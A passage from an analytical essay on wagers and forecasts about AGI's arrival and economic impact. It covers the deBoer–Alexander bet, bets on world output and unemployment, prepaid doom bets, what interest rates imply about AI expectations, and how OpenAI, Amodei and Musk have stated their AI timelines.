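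DeBoer's settlement date is also too early for some of the statistics he chose. The US Census Bureau usually publishes each year's Gini coefficient the following September, so the latest one available on 14 February 2029 would be for 2027. Moll and his opponents avoided this problem by waiting for BEA to publish the figure they need.

### Alexander's answer

Alexander declined the three-year bet but offered the same one for 2036. In a reply quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he explained that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that effects this profound might take a few more years. According to an interview summary in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer considered this a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one.

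As a criticism of Alexander, this is mostly unfair. Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, published that June, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He then estimates a "diffusion gap", the time between an AI that *could* do 90% of those jobs and the moment when AI *does* at least half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. If the two are independent, the chance of both AGI by 2027 and a gap of under three years is

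0.25 × 0.25 = 6%,

and even then the jobs might not go until 2030. He had also said, when *AI 2027* came out, that he gave only about a 20% chance to events moving as fast as the scenario. DeBoer's complaint is fairer to people who had promised quicker effects, such as Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who had said that very week that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months.

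Alexander's counter-offer would need new limits. Growth of about 3% a year, which is fast but not extraordinary, would make the economy 35% larger in ten years, and deBoer would lose even if AI had done nothing remarkable.

### Combining the seventeen estimates

In February 2026, traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of being right about all 17 conditions. That is lower than their April estimate for any single condition, as it should be, because all 17 can't be more likely to hold than any one of them. For example, the April estimate that no occupational category has halved was 71%.

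Multiplying the 17 estimates together gives only 8%. But multiplication is correct only if the conditions are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the others no more likely to fail. For example, three conditions might each fail in ten of 100 equally likely futures. If the failures are independent, all three conditions hold in about 73 futures (0.9³). If they all fail in the same ten futures, they all hold in the other 90. Most realistic cases lie between these.

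DeBoer's conditions would tend to fail together. An AI that replaced half of all lawyers and programmers would probably also raise productivity, cut the remaining programmers' wages and shrink the advantage of having a degree. A severe depression would also breach several limits at once. The chance that every condition holds is therefore higher than it would be if they failed independently.

The separate estimates for each condition are probably also too low. Traders gave an 8% chance that the US Gini coefficient, now just under 0.5, would reach 0.60 or more within three years, which would be a very large change. Few people bother to correct such a price, because betting against this at 92 would earn only about 9% in play money, and not until 2029. One trader thought that nearly all the conditions had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, except possibly the one on occupations.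 An automated trader running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance of all 17 holding at 85% to 90%. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance, provided that the occupational categories were broad.

If the 61% and the 71% are both roughly right, the other 16 conditions have an 86% chance of all holding when the occupations condition holds (0.61 / 0.71). Most of deBoer's risk therefore comes from the occupations condition, which has the loosest wording.

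### Bets on world output and unemployment

Matthew Barnett, who lost the benchmark bet on seven milestones, has also bet on economic growth. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of two of Barnett's bets, one with Ted Sanders, who sees very little chance that AGI will supercharge growth by 2043, and a similar one with Caplan, made in 2023. Caplan later bet with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Vasco Grilo and the forecaster David Manheim bet on unemployment instead, as Grilo describes in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (2025).

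| Bettor for and against | Event | Deadline | Stakes for and against | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, Sanders | World output or energy use in some year is over 130% of its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | $1,000, $4,000 | 20% |
| Barnett, Caplan | World output in some year is over 130% of its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | $500, $2,000 | 20% |
| Karnofsky, Caplan | World output in some year is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000, $5,000 | 17% |
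| Manheim, Grilo | US unemployment averages more than 8% over 2027 | End of 2027 | $1,000, $2,000 | 33% |

Barnett's reasoning starts from the supply of workers. People take decades to raise and train, but companies can copy software cheaply and build more hardware to run it. A workforce of AIs could therefore expand very quickly and improve its own performance as it grew. Caplan thinks hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones, would hold back such growth. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" where assembling the right building permits takes a decade. But Barnett wins the bet if output grows by just over 30%, so Caplan has to rule out much slower growth than his question suggests. One of Caplan's readers added that countries that refused to change might lose out to those that changed.

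The second condition in Sanders's bet partly protects Barnett against poor economic statistics. Energy use is a physical quantity, and a huge workforce of AIs would need a great deal of power even if economists failed to measure what it produced.

Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad, so the bet lets him win in either case. World output would have to grow by about 7% a year to quadruple over 20 years, so he could win through fast, sustained growth that never met Barnett's condition. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he and Karnofsky will measure output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". For example, Caplan would count things that autonomous AIs built in outer space even if no country's statistics included them.

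That flexibility means Caplan has to make the estimate himself, and he would owe $5,000 if he ruled in Karnofsky's favor. The terms reduce this conflict of interest by letting Karnofsky win if it is merely plausible that output passed either threshold. But the result still depends on Caplan's honesty, which official figures were supposed to make unnecessary.

Manheim's reasons for expecting high unemployment show that such a bet can be only loosely related to AI. He believed that if AI companies continued to do better, they would probably displace workers, and that if they did not, the stock market would crash and a recession could follow. Unemployment could therefore pass 8% whether AI succeeded or fell short of expectations. He also had a reason unrelated to AI, his pessimism about US economic policy under Donald Trump.

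Grilo and Manheim settle their bet on the unemployment rate in FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A reader asked what would happen if there was no reliable figure, but they had not discussed what to do if FRED stopped reporting one. In September 2025 Manheim suggested that they could choose an arbiter or call the bet off if data collection stopped for political reasons. Within weeks, a government shutdown interrupted the survey behind the rate, and there is no official figure for October 2025. Neither side in a bet controls the statistics, but a government can change, delay or fail to collect them.

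### When AGI and the figures diverge

A machine might be able to do most jobs for years before the effect appeared in GDP, because employers have to find out what the machine can do, reorganise the work and satisfy regulators. Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they had become invaluable for most jobs, and that regulation delayed even the self-driving taxi company Waymo by about five years. He expects AI to spread faster, partly because AGI could do the work of the IT department that a company would otherwise have to hire. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and growth explodes around the end of that decade. If that is right, Moll and Ho will collect their winnings in early 2034, about three years after AGI arrives.

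This delay also makes growth a poor warning sign. Alexander's median estimate is that AI would take four years to go from doing 90% of knowledge work to surpassing the greatest human experts in most fields, less than half his median estimate for how long AI would take to spread through the economy. Someone who waited for the GDP figures before taking AGI seriously might by then be dealing with a much more capable AI.

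GDP could also miss some of what AI produces. On Caplan's blog, Bet On It, readers argued over what would happen if automation made many goods nearly free. One said GDP would still count these goods properly because real output is adjusted for prices. Another replied that this works if all prices fall together, but perhaps not if factory goods become cheap while services provided by people stay expensive. The problem is clearest when the price falls to zero. If a family gets advice from a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500 for it, the family is better off, but GDP loses the lawyer's fee and may record very little in its place.

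A threshold can also be crossed for reasons other than AI. DeBoer's conditions do not mention causes, so he could lose the bet because of another pandemic or a financial collapse. A nuclear war could halve world output and win the bet for Karnofsky. Very fast growth has fewer causes besides AI, but mobilising for war is one. US output grew by 17% or more in each year from 1941 to 1943. No quarter since the BEA's quarterly series began in 1947 would have met the conditions of the Moll bet. A 15% rise above the previous peak would therefore still be good evidence that something as drastic as a world war or AGI had happened, and it would be easy to tell which.

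Bettors could require that AI be the cause, but they would then need a judge to decide how many jobs were lost to AI and how many to a recession at the same time. A threshold above recent peaks, like deBoer's 18%, needs no judge, but it would miss any smaller effect and could still be crossed in a depression like that of the 1930s, when US unemployment reached about 25%.

Because of these gaps, the two possible results of a growth bet are not equally informative about AGI. Take an onlooker who gives AGI by 2033 a 50% chance. She thinks that 15% growth would appear by the deadline in one case in five if AGI arrived, and in one case in a hundred if it didn't. If the growth appears, her probability that AGI has arrived should rise to

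(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 95%.

If it doesn't appear, her probability should fall only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 45%.

DeBoer's bet has the same weakness over its shorter period. If AGI arrives in 2031, as in Alexander's most likely scenario, all 17 conditions could easily hold in February 2029, so a win for deBoer would give Alexander little reason to change his mind.

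## Setting the odds, the stakes and the payment

The break-even formula for Anna and Ben's bet assumes that a pound is worth the same to them whether or not AGI arrives. But Anna might expect AGI to make her so rich that another £300 hardly matters, or to kill her before she can spend it, while Ben expects money to matter as much as ever. They will also wait years for a result, and the loser may not pay. For these reasons, two people can sincerely disagree about AGI and still find no odds that suit them both.

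### What money is worth after AGI

Anna stakes L to win W, and p is still the probability that the event happens. Let a be the value of a pound to her if it does, and b the value of a pound if it doesn't. Her average gain is then p × a × W − (1 − p) × b × L, which is zero when

p = bL / (bL + aW).

If a and b are equal, they cancel out and leave the original formula. But suppose that Anna thinks winnings after AGI would be worth a tenth as much to her. With a = 0.1 and b = 1, her break-even probability for staking £100 against Ben's £300 is

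100 / (100 + 0.1 × 300) = 77%,

up from 25%. If she gives AGI a 40% chance, she should turn the bet down, and she should keep refusing until Ben puts up at least £1,500. Ben gives AGI a 10% chance and thinks a pound will still be a pound, so the most he can sensibly put up against her £100 is £900. They disagree by 30 percentage points and cannot bet.

AGI could also make money more valuable to some people. Maresca (2025) models an economy in which households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, because richer households will control more of the AI labour afterwards. Someone who expects to lose her job to a machine might value £300 more after AGI than before it. If a pound were worth twice as much to Anna after AGI, her break-even point would fall to 14%. Someone who sees only the stakes cannot tell whether her break-even point was 14%, 25% or 77%.

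### Waiting for the money

The obvious protection against a loser who refuses to pay is escrow, in which a third party holds both stakes until the result. This can be expensive over a long period. Suppose Anna and Ben's £400 sits in an account that only keeps up with inflation, when either could have earned 5% a year above inflation in shares. After ten years, Ben's £300 would have grown to £489 in shares, so he would do worse by betting even if he were certain to win the £400 pot. At these odds, his profit would be gone after six years. If the account paid no interest, inflation of 3% a year would also reduce the pot's value by about a quarter over the decade.

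The third party can invest the pot instead. Long Bets, which hosts Kurzweil and Kapor's wager, does this, but half of the growth goes to the Long Now Foundation, according to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. The site also accepts only even odds, so Brundage could not have offered Marcus 10:1 there.

Or the bettors can keep their money until the end, as Moll and MacAskill have done in a bet whose stakes rise with inflation. Neither side loses investment returns, but each has to allow for the chance that the other won't pay. Kozdrowicki, for example, didn't pay Levy. If Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that Ben would pay, her £300 of winnings is worth £240 to her, and her break-even point rises from 25% to 29%.

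Caplan and Karnofsky's bet on world output runs for two decades. They agreed that if either of them dies or becomes incapacitated before it is resolved, nobody owes any money, but a backup judge will still name a winner. Otherwise the loser must pay and publicly concede within three months of a clear result.

### Prepaid bets

None of this helps someone who expects AI to kill everyone. Her winnings would be worth nothing if she were right, so a is zero and the break-even probability is 100% whatever the odds. She can instead make a prepaid bet, in which the optimist pays her at once and she pays back more if the world survives.

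The best-known prepaid bet is between Caplan and Yudkowsky. In January 2017, Caplan announced that he had just sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human values has ended the world before 1 January 2030. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) reproduces the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth, and nobody may argue that an AGI has already ended the world and is deceiving everyone. Caplan's claim passes to his heirs, and Yudkowsky's debt passes to his main heir if the inheritance is worth more than $200.

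Doubling in 13 years equals a return of 5.5% a year above inflation, so Caplan described his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that figure. Yudkowsky got something close to an ordinary loan.

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, accepted much worse terms in April 2026. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying him $250. If the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030, Colbourn will repay $500 in real terms. The money has about 3.7 years to double, so the annual cost r to Colbourn is given by

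250 × (1 + r)^3.7 = 500, or r = 21%.

Whether that is worth paying depends on the chance q that he never has to repay. Suppose he could earn 5% a year above inflation on money he has now, which would turn $250 into about $299 by 2030. He breaks even when his expected repayment equals that sum:

500 × (1 − q) = 299, or q = 40%.

The 40% threshold applies only if Colbourn has no cheaper way of getting the money early. If a bank would lend him $250 at 5%, he would have to repay $299 if he survived and, as in the bet with Caplan, nothing if everybody died. The loan would therefore be better for him than the bet, however likely he thought the catastrophe was.

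### Colbourn's €10,000

Colbourn had already made a larger bet on similar terms with Vasco Grilo, who sent €10,000 to PauseAI (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice. Grilo currently favours The Humane League, which campaigns for farmed animals.

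Grilo puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, so his worry was whether Colbourn would pay. Grilo's shares might have earned 5% a year, turning €10,000 into about €12,000, so he needed to expect to get back at least 60% of the €20,000. Colbourn saw roughly a 50% chance of never having to repay. He also thought €10,000 would do more good at PauseAI in 2024 than nearly twice as much at the end of 2027, when it might be too late.

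Readers objected that he could borrow the €10,000 and repay perhaps €15,000. He answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that the interest rate on his cryptocurrency-backed loan was about 10% a year and might rise above 15%. Even at 15%, he would have owed only about €16,700, although he could have lost his collateral if cryptocurrency prices had halved.

A more damaging objection is that prepaid bets are hard to guarantee. If Colbourn locks up €20,000 to prove that he can pay, he ties up twice what he received, and he could have given €10,000 of it to PauseAI without betting. If he locks up nothing, his opponent has to trust him to save for 2028 even though he thinks the world may be about to end. Colbourn considered using his house as security but had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. He relied instead on his reputation, which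 he said he valued more than the money. That may be enough between people who know each other, but it is hard to see how strangers could make large prepaid bets.

### Settling up every two years

Anna could also avoid the problem of worthless winnings by collecting some of them before AGI arrives. Besiroglu proposed a method in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), using five-year periods as his example. When Barnett and Besiroglu offered their bet on seven milestones, they gave opponents the option of using it with two-year contracts. It works like this:

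1. Two people bet on a distant event at agreed odds.
2. After two years, each privately tells a trusted intermediary what probability they now give the event, and the intermediary announces both figures at once.
3. Either person can then end the bet. The payment depends on how far the average of the two new figures has moved from the original odds, and in whose favour.
4. Each must accept further bets from the other at the probability they have just reported.
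5. If neither ends the bet, it runs for another two years.

Anna and Ben's original odds implied a probability of 25%, with £400 at stake in total. If Anna reports 50% at the first review and Ben reports 20%, their average is 35%, ten points above the original probability, and Ben might pay her 10% of £400, or £40.

The compulsory further bets are meant to discourage lying. If Anna believes 50% but reports 80%, she raises the average by 15 points and gains £60. But Ben can then make her bet at 80%, staking £80 to win £20 on an outcome she thinks is only 50% likely. She expects to lose £30 for every £100 in the new pot, so a pot of £200 cancels out her gain. In general, the further bets have to be at least half the size of the original one, which is a much bigger commitment than the first stake suggests.

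One reader pointed out that one bettor could have to pay the other even if neither had changed their mind. If Anna had believed 40% all along and Ben 20%, their average at the first review would be 30%, and Anna would collect £20 because the original odds favoured her. Besiroglu replied that whoever gets the better odds has an advantage in any bet, which is true, but it makes the payment a poor sign of who has been proved right.

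Another reader doubted that an opponent whom you consider irrational would move towards the truth just because two years had passed. This is the more serious problem, because if strong evidence for AGI appears and Ben refuses to change his view, he keeps the average down and pays less. The reader suggested betting on nearer events the two sides disagree about, such as the milestones in Barnett and Besiroglu's list. Those have their own weaknesses, but an opponent's stubbornness can't affect the result.

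### Buying shares instead

Someone who only wants to profit from being right about AI can trade in the markets without finding an opponent to bet against. *Betting on AI risk*, a post on the blog *Strange Loop Canon*, asks why people who fear AI don't trade on that belief, and gives two common answers. Some say they did, by buying Nvidia, and got rich. Others say nobody can trade on an unforeseeable event.

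An investor in shares doesn't need a judge or have to trust a particular person, and can sell while money still has its ordinary value. But shares are a bet on a company's profits. Someone who bought Nvidia in 2022 because she expected AGI by 2030 made the same gain as someone who only expected high demand for chatbots. Her profit is therefore not evidence that AGI will arrive by 2030, and a crash in AI shares would be only weak evidence that it won't.

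### The argument from interest rates

If AGI will make everyone either very rich or dead, there is little reason to save for afterwards. People who believed this would spend and borrow more, which would raise real interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023, when 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or the markets were badly wrong about it. They preferred interest rates to share prices because expecting either outcome would raise rates, whereas extinction would make shares worthless and rapid growth might raise their price. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) is the academic version of the argument.

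In March 2026, the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%, the highest for at least 20 years but not unusual historically. Basil Halperin argued that month, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that this meant markets did not confidently expect anything like 30% annual growth. He added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether growth was going to be 5% instead of the usual 2% or 3%.

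A smaller chance of AGI would be hard to detect in interest rates too. Suppose investors see a chance q that the money a bond repays in h years will be worthless to them. They will pay only (1 − q) times as much for the bond, which multiplies its gross annual return by (1 − q)^(−1/h). A 50% chance within ten years would add about seven percentage points to the ten-year rate, an obvious change. A 10% chance within 30 years would add less than 0.4 points to the 30-year rate, and ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide that. Today's rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't expect AGI to make money worthless soon, but weak evidence that they have ruled it out.

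Savers' expectations may not be a reliable forecast. In a comment on a companion post, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a reader argued that no analyst is paid to find out whether the world has a 1% or a 10% chance of ending so that a client can spend money sooner. A trader who spots a mispriced share can profit by correcting the price, but one who expects AGI and bets on higher interest rates profits only if millions of ordinary savers come to share her view while money still matters. She could spend all her own savings without affecting the world's interest rates. This objection is persuasive, and it suggests that the 30-year rate reflects the expectations of people with pensions more than those of the best-informed investors.

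Other critics question whether rates would rise at all. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar in 2040 could buy a treatment for dementia that doesn't exist today, people might save more for 2040, and rates would fall.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier. Under the simplest economic model, this means the average release led investors to expect either slightly slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, which is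 a surprising response to faster progress in AI.

The model can't show which extreme outcome investors had in mind. In an earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi explained that "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on bonds, because an extra dollar is useless to people who are dead or already have everything they want.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and a co-author, offers a less gloomy explanation for the falling yields. Faster growth raises tax revenue far more than it raises government spending. By official US estimates, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Good news about AI could therefore make government debt safer and lower its yield. This is plausible for small changes in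 growth, but it would be surprising if the effect kept real rates below 3% while investors expected the economy to grow by 30% a year. In any case, Anna and Ben can't use bond yields to work out the value of a pound after AGI, so they have to estimate it themselves.

### What an offer or a refusal reveals

Caplan wrote in 2026 that he had never met anyone predicting doom who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their final years, which he thinks they obviously would do if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain that the world will end by 2030, but it is much weaker against someone who gives it a 20% chance. If she can borrow at 10% above inflation for four years, she expects to repay £1.17 for every pound she borrows (0.8 × 1.1⁴), and she will probably spend the 2030s in debt. Colbourn was far more pessimistic than that, but the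 banks turned him down.

The bets that people have accepted are also weaker evidence of belief than they seem. Yudkowsky borrowed $100 at 5.5%, which someone with no fear of AI might have done. Colbourn's €10,000 is better evidence, because a 21% real rate is a bad deal for anyone who expects to be alive to pay it. But he said he mainly wanted to show how serious he was, and one of his readers thought it slightly harmful to present a financially losing bet as a statement of belief when the real return was publicity. An activist with milder fears might pay the same amount for the attention. Colbourn does risk looking foolish in 2028, though, and that should deter an insincere bettor more than a sincere one, who thinks embarrassment is less likely.

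A weak offer can be more informative than either a bet or a refusal. A blogger who had given 60% odds to growth of the kind described in *AI 2027* was challenged to bet on his near-term predictions. He offered only to bet that US GDP would grow by at least 10% in at least one of the next 15 years. His challenger said he must be wildly risk-averse, not believe what he wrote, or be leaving out the fine print. The last explanation was mostly right, as the blogger replied that he put such growth by 2029 at below 50% and wouldn't be shocked if AI's explosive improvement took another decade or so. The offer showed that he had a much later date in mind than readers might have taken from his article, but not that he was insincere.

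Refusals are harder to interpret. Anna, for whom winnings after AGI are worth a tenth as much, would refuse to stake £100 against £300 even if she gave AGI a 70% chance. A refusal may also reflect how much money she has. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, someone with £20,000 who stakes £10,000 at even odds needs a 63% chance of winning to break even, whereas someone with £1 million needs barely more than 50%. Smaller stakes remove most of this effect, but bluffing then costs little. Donating the winnings, as Marcus and Brundage have pledged to do, also makes bluffing easier because the money matters less to the bettors personally.

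Someone who declines a bet may still stand by her claim but object to the wording or the odds, as some readers did with Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet. Alexander turned down deBoer's deadline and proposed a later one, so readers could learn more about his beliefs than they could about Musk's, since Musk stayed silent.

A challenger who wants to know what Anna believes can therefore ask her to write the terms, choose a stake she could comfortably lose, and name the odds at which she would take each side. If she would bet on AGI at an implied probability of 20% and against it at 50%, her own estimate is probably somewhere between the two, after allowing for what she thinks money will be worth. If she keeps repeating a confident date but won't name odds for any wording or sum, the challenger can reasonably suspect that she doesn't mean it. But she may just disapprove of gambling, in which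 case she can still publish a probability.

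## Company targets and executives' dates

AI company executives often give dates for AGI, but hardly any have bet on one. They have a financial interest in being believed, because a date that impresses investors can raise a company's value years before that date, and the company doesn't have to return the investment if the date passes without AGI. Executives also know things outsiders don't, such as how the next model is doing in training, so their dates deserve some attention, but how much depends on whether they are making a forecast, setting a target or selling something.

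A forecast is wrong if the event doesn't happen. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), for example, OpenAI forecast that AI would be capable of very small discoveries in 2026. A target fails if the organisation doesn't reach it. A sales claim describes what a product can do now, and it fails if customers can't get the product to do that. OpenAI's president came close to a sales claim when he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at Astra's launch. But he gave no definition, test or threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), so customers had nothing to check.

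### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). Altman posted afterwards that these were internal goals, that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, and that OpenAI might totally fail. The Information still called the dates a "very specific prediction".

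The dates have not moved since, but OpenAI's descriptions of what will arrive on them have:

| When | Intern, by September 2026 | Researcher, by March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Significantly speeds up human research | Fully autonomous, runs its own research projects |
| March 2026 | Handles tasks that would take a person a few days | A system of many agents that does research |
| June 2026 | | AI "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, in tandem with staff |
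| September 2026 | Does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision |

The October descriptions are from The Decoder's account of Pachocki's presentation. Heaven (2026) reported the "few days" standard in March, in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* for *MIT Technology Review*. To its credit, OpenAI therefore set the standard before seeing the results.

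On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". Much of the evidence in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) concerns how heavily researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves. By mid-August the research staff were getting 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many people the agents could replace.

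The agents' success rates are more relevant evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to review tasks that researchers had given to agents, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

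That doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because the claim is about a system that works "under human direction", and human interns ask for help too. But an intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to a researcher redoing the hard part, and OpenAI hasn't said how much help the system can receive before the work no longer counts as its own. OpenAI also described success in detail only for tasks of up to eight hours, whereas the definition depends on tasks that take a few days.

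OpenAI published better figures in a November update. By October, agents were completing an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The October success rate was about a quarter lower for tasks roughly twice as long. If it kept falling by a quarter with each doubling, agents in the autumn of 2026 would finish only about 20% of three-day tasks unaided (0.35 × 0.76²), though this is a rough extrapolation from two points.

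Some of the improvement may not be due to better models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The effect could be large, because agents succeeded alone at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If a team split its requests evenly between the two, its success rate would be 52%. If it then sent four monitoring jobs for every coding job, the rate would rise to 68% with the same model.

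### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can check very little of this. They can't see the tasks, the classifier's mistakes or the sessions that OpenAI left out because their outcome was uncertain. But OpenAI did describe its methods and publish figures that weaken its headline claim, which a company interested only in publicity might not have done.

Whether OpenAI met its goal is hard to judge, more because of how the goal is defined than because data are missing. Saying that a system "can" carry out tasks of a few days could mean that it has done so twice or that it does so nine times in ten. OpenAI has almost certainly met the weaker standard, which would have been hard to fail. It has not shown that it met the stronger one, which is closer to what most people would expect of an intern, and its own November figures make it doubtful that it did.

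OpenAI could instead have compared the system with actual interns. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. His employer sells the model, but his comparison suggests a fair test. A panel could give the same twenty projects to the model and to summer interns, with equal supervision, and mark the results without knowing which were the model's.

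The 2028 target is even vaguer. In June OpenAI described it as an "internal belief" about a "significant fraction" of its research. If that means a fraction of working time, it had already reached 76% by August, when there were 3.1 agent days for each human day (3.1 / 4.1). But the fraction was tiny if it refers to deciding what to investigate, since high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

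The source of research ideas is probably the best thing to watch before 2028, because the ability to come up with them separates a researcher from a very fast assistant. Infobae reports that the staff who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some of them developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed all their ideas to people. These accounts are all recollections from staff with a stake in the matter.

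### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, spoke about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said programming was not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that in twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" (transcript in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025).

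So the 90% was due by 10 September 2025. He didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the claim with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own programmers or to the whole industry. Many people took him to mean all programmers.

On that reading, Amodei was wrong. Alphabet told investors in October 2025 that AI was generating nearly half of Google's code, and Google had adopted AI earlier than most companies that employ programmers. Amodei said at a Salesforce conference the same month that the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI risk, doubted that it was true even of Anthropic.

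Anthropic's later figure somewhat supports the doubt. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the share had passed 90%, the company would probably have said so. Yet Amodei and Anthropic could both be right, because some of the code a model writes is never merged (added to the shared program). Suppose a programmer has Claude write 1,000 lines, discards 600 of them, and adds 100 of her own. Claude has written 91% of all the lines (1,000 / 1,100) but only 80% of those she merges (400 / 500).

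Amodei named neither the company nor the measure, so he could choose both afterwards. A checkable version would have predicted AI's share of the lines merged at, say, five named companies during September 2025, with a rule for lines that a person had edited. That prediction would probably have been wrong, although a prediction that AI would still be writing a tenth of Anthropic's code in 2026 would have been much less accurate.

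Some of his critics also attacked a claim he didn't make. He had said in the same answer that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions, so he isn't refuted if Anthropic still employs programmers. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually, but he gave no date.

In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he had expected over three years, give or take "a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a forecast about the decade but far too wide for one with a window of three to six months, because a one-year error would be at least twice as long as the window.

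At the think tank that evening, he made a more useful prediction: in two, three or perhaps four years, models would be as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields and able to do any job that a person can do remotely. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent" and said that people would laugh at him for ten years if he was wrong. The abilities he described are close to many definitions of AGI, and the prediction has a last date, March 2029, and something like a probability. It still needs a test for "as intelligent as", but a forecaster could grade it more easily than his statement about code.

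### Elon Musk's dates

Elon Musk, who apparently never replied to Marcus's offers to bet, has been giving dates for longer than most executives. The statements below come from his interviews with *The New York Times* and the investor Nicolai Tangen, his appearance at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and his posts on Twitter, now X.

| When he spoke | Where | What he expected | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
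| July 2020 | *The New York Times* | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | July 2025 |
| May 2022 | Twitter | AGI by 2029, or he would be surprised | End of 2029 |
| April 2024 | Tangen interview | AI smarter than any one human around the end of the next year | End of 2025 |
| October 2025 | X | A 10% chance, and rising, that Grok 5 would achieve AGI | None |
| January 2026 | Davos | AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, or the next at the latest | End of 2027 |

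Two of these dates have passed. Both statements look false if "smarter" means anything close to AGI, because models at the end of 2025 still couldn't learn a job as an employee does. But "smarter" has no agreed test, and a defender could point to the many exams on which those models beat nearly everyone.

In the table, Musk's date moved four years later between 2020 and 2022, then four years earlier by 2024. People sometimes accuse him of simply pushing his date back each year, an accusation that fits the last few years better. In the 21 months between the Tangen interview and Davos, his latest date moved by 24 months.

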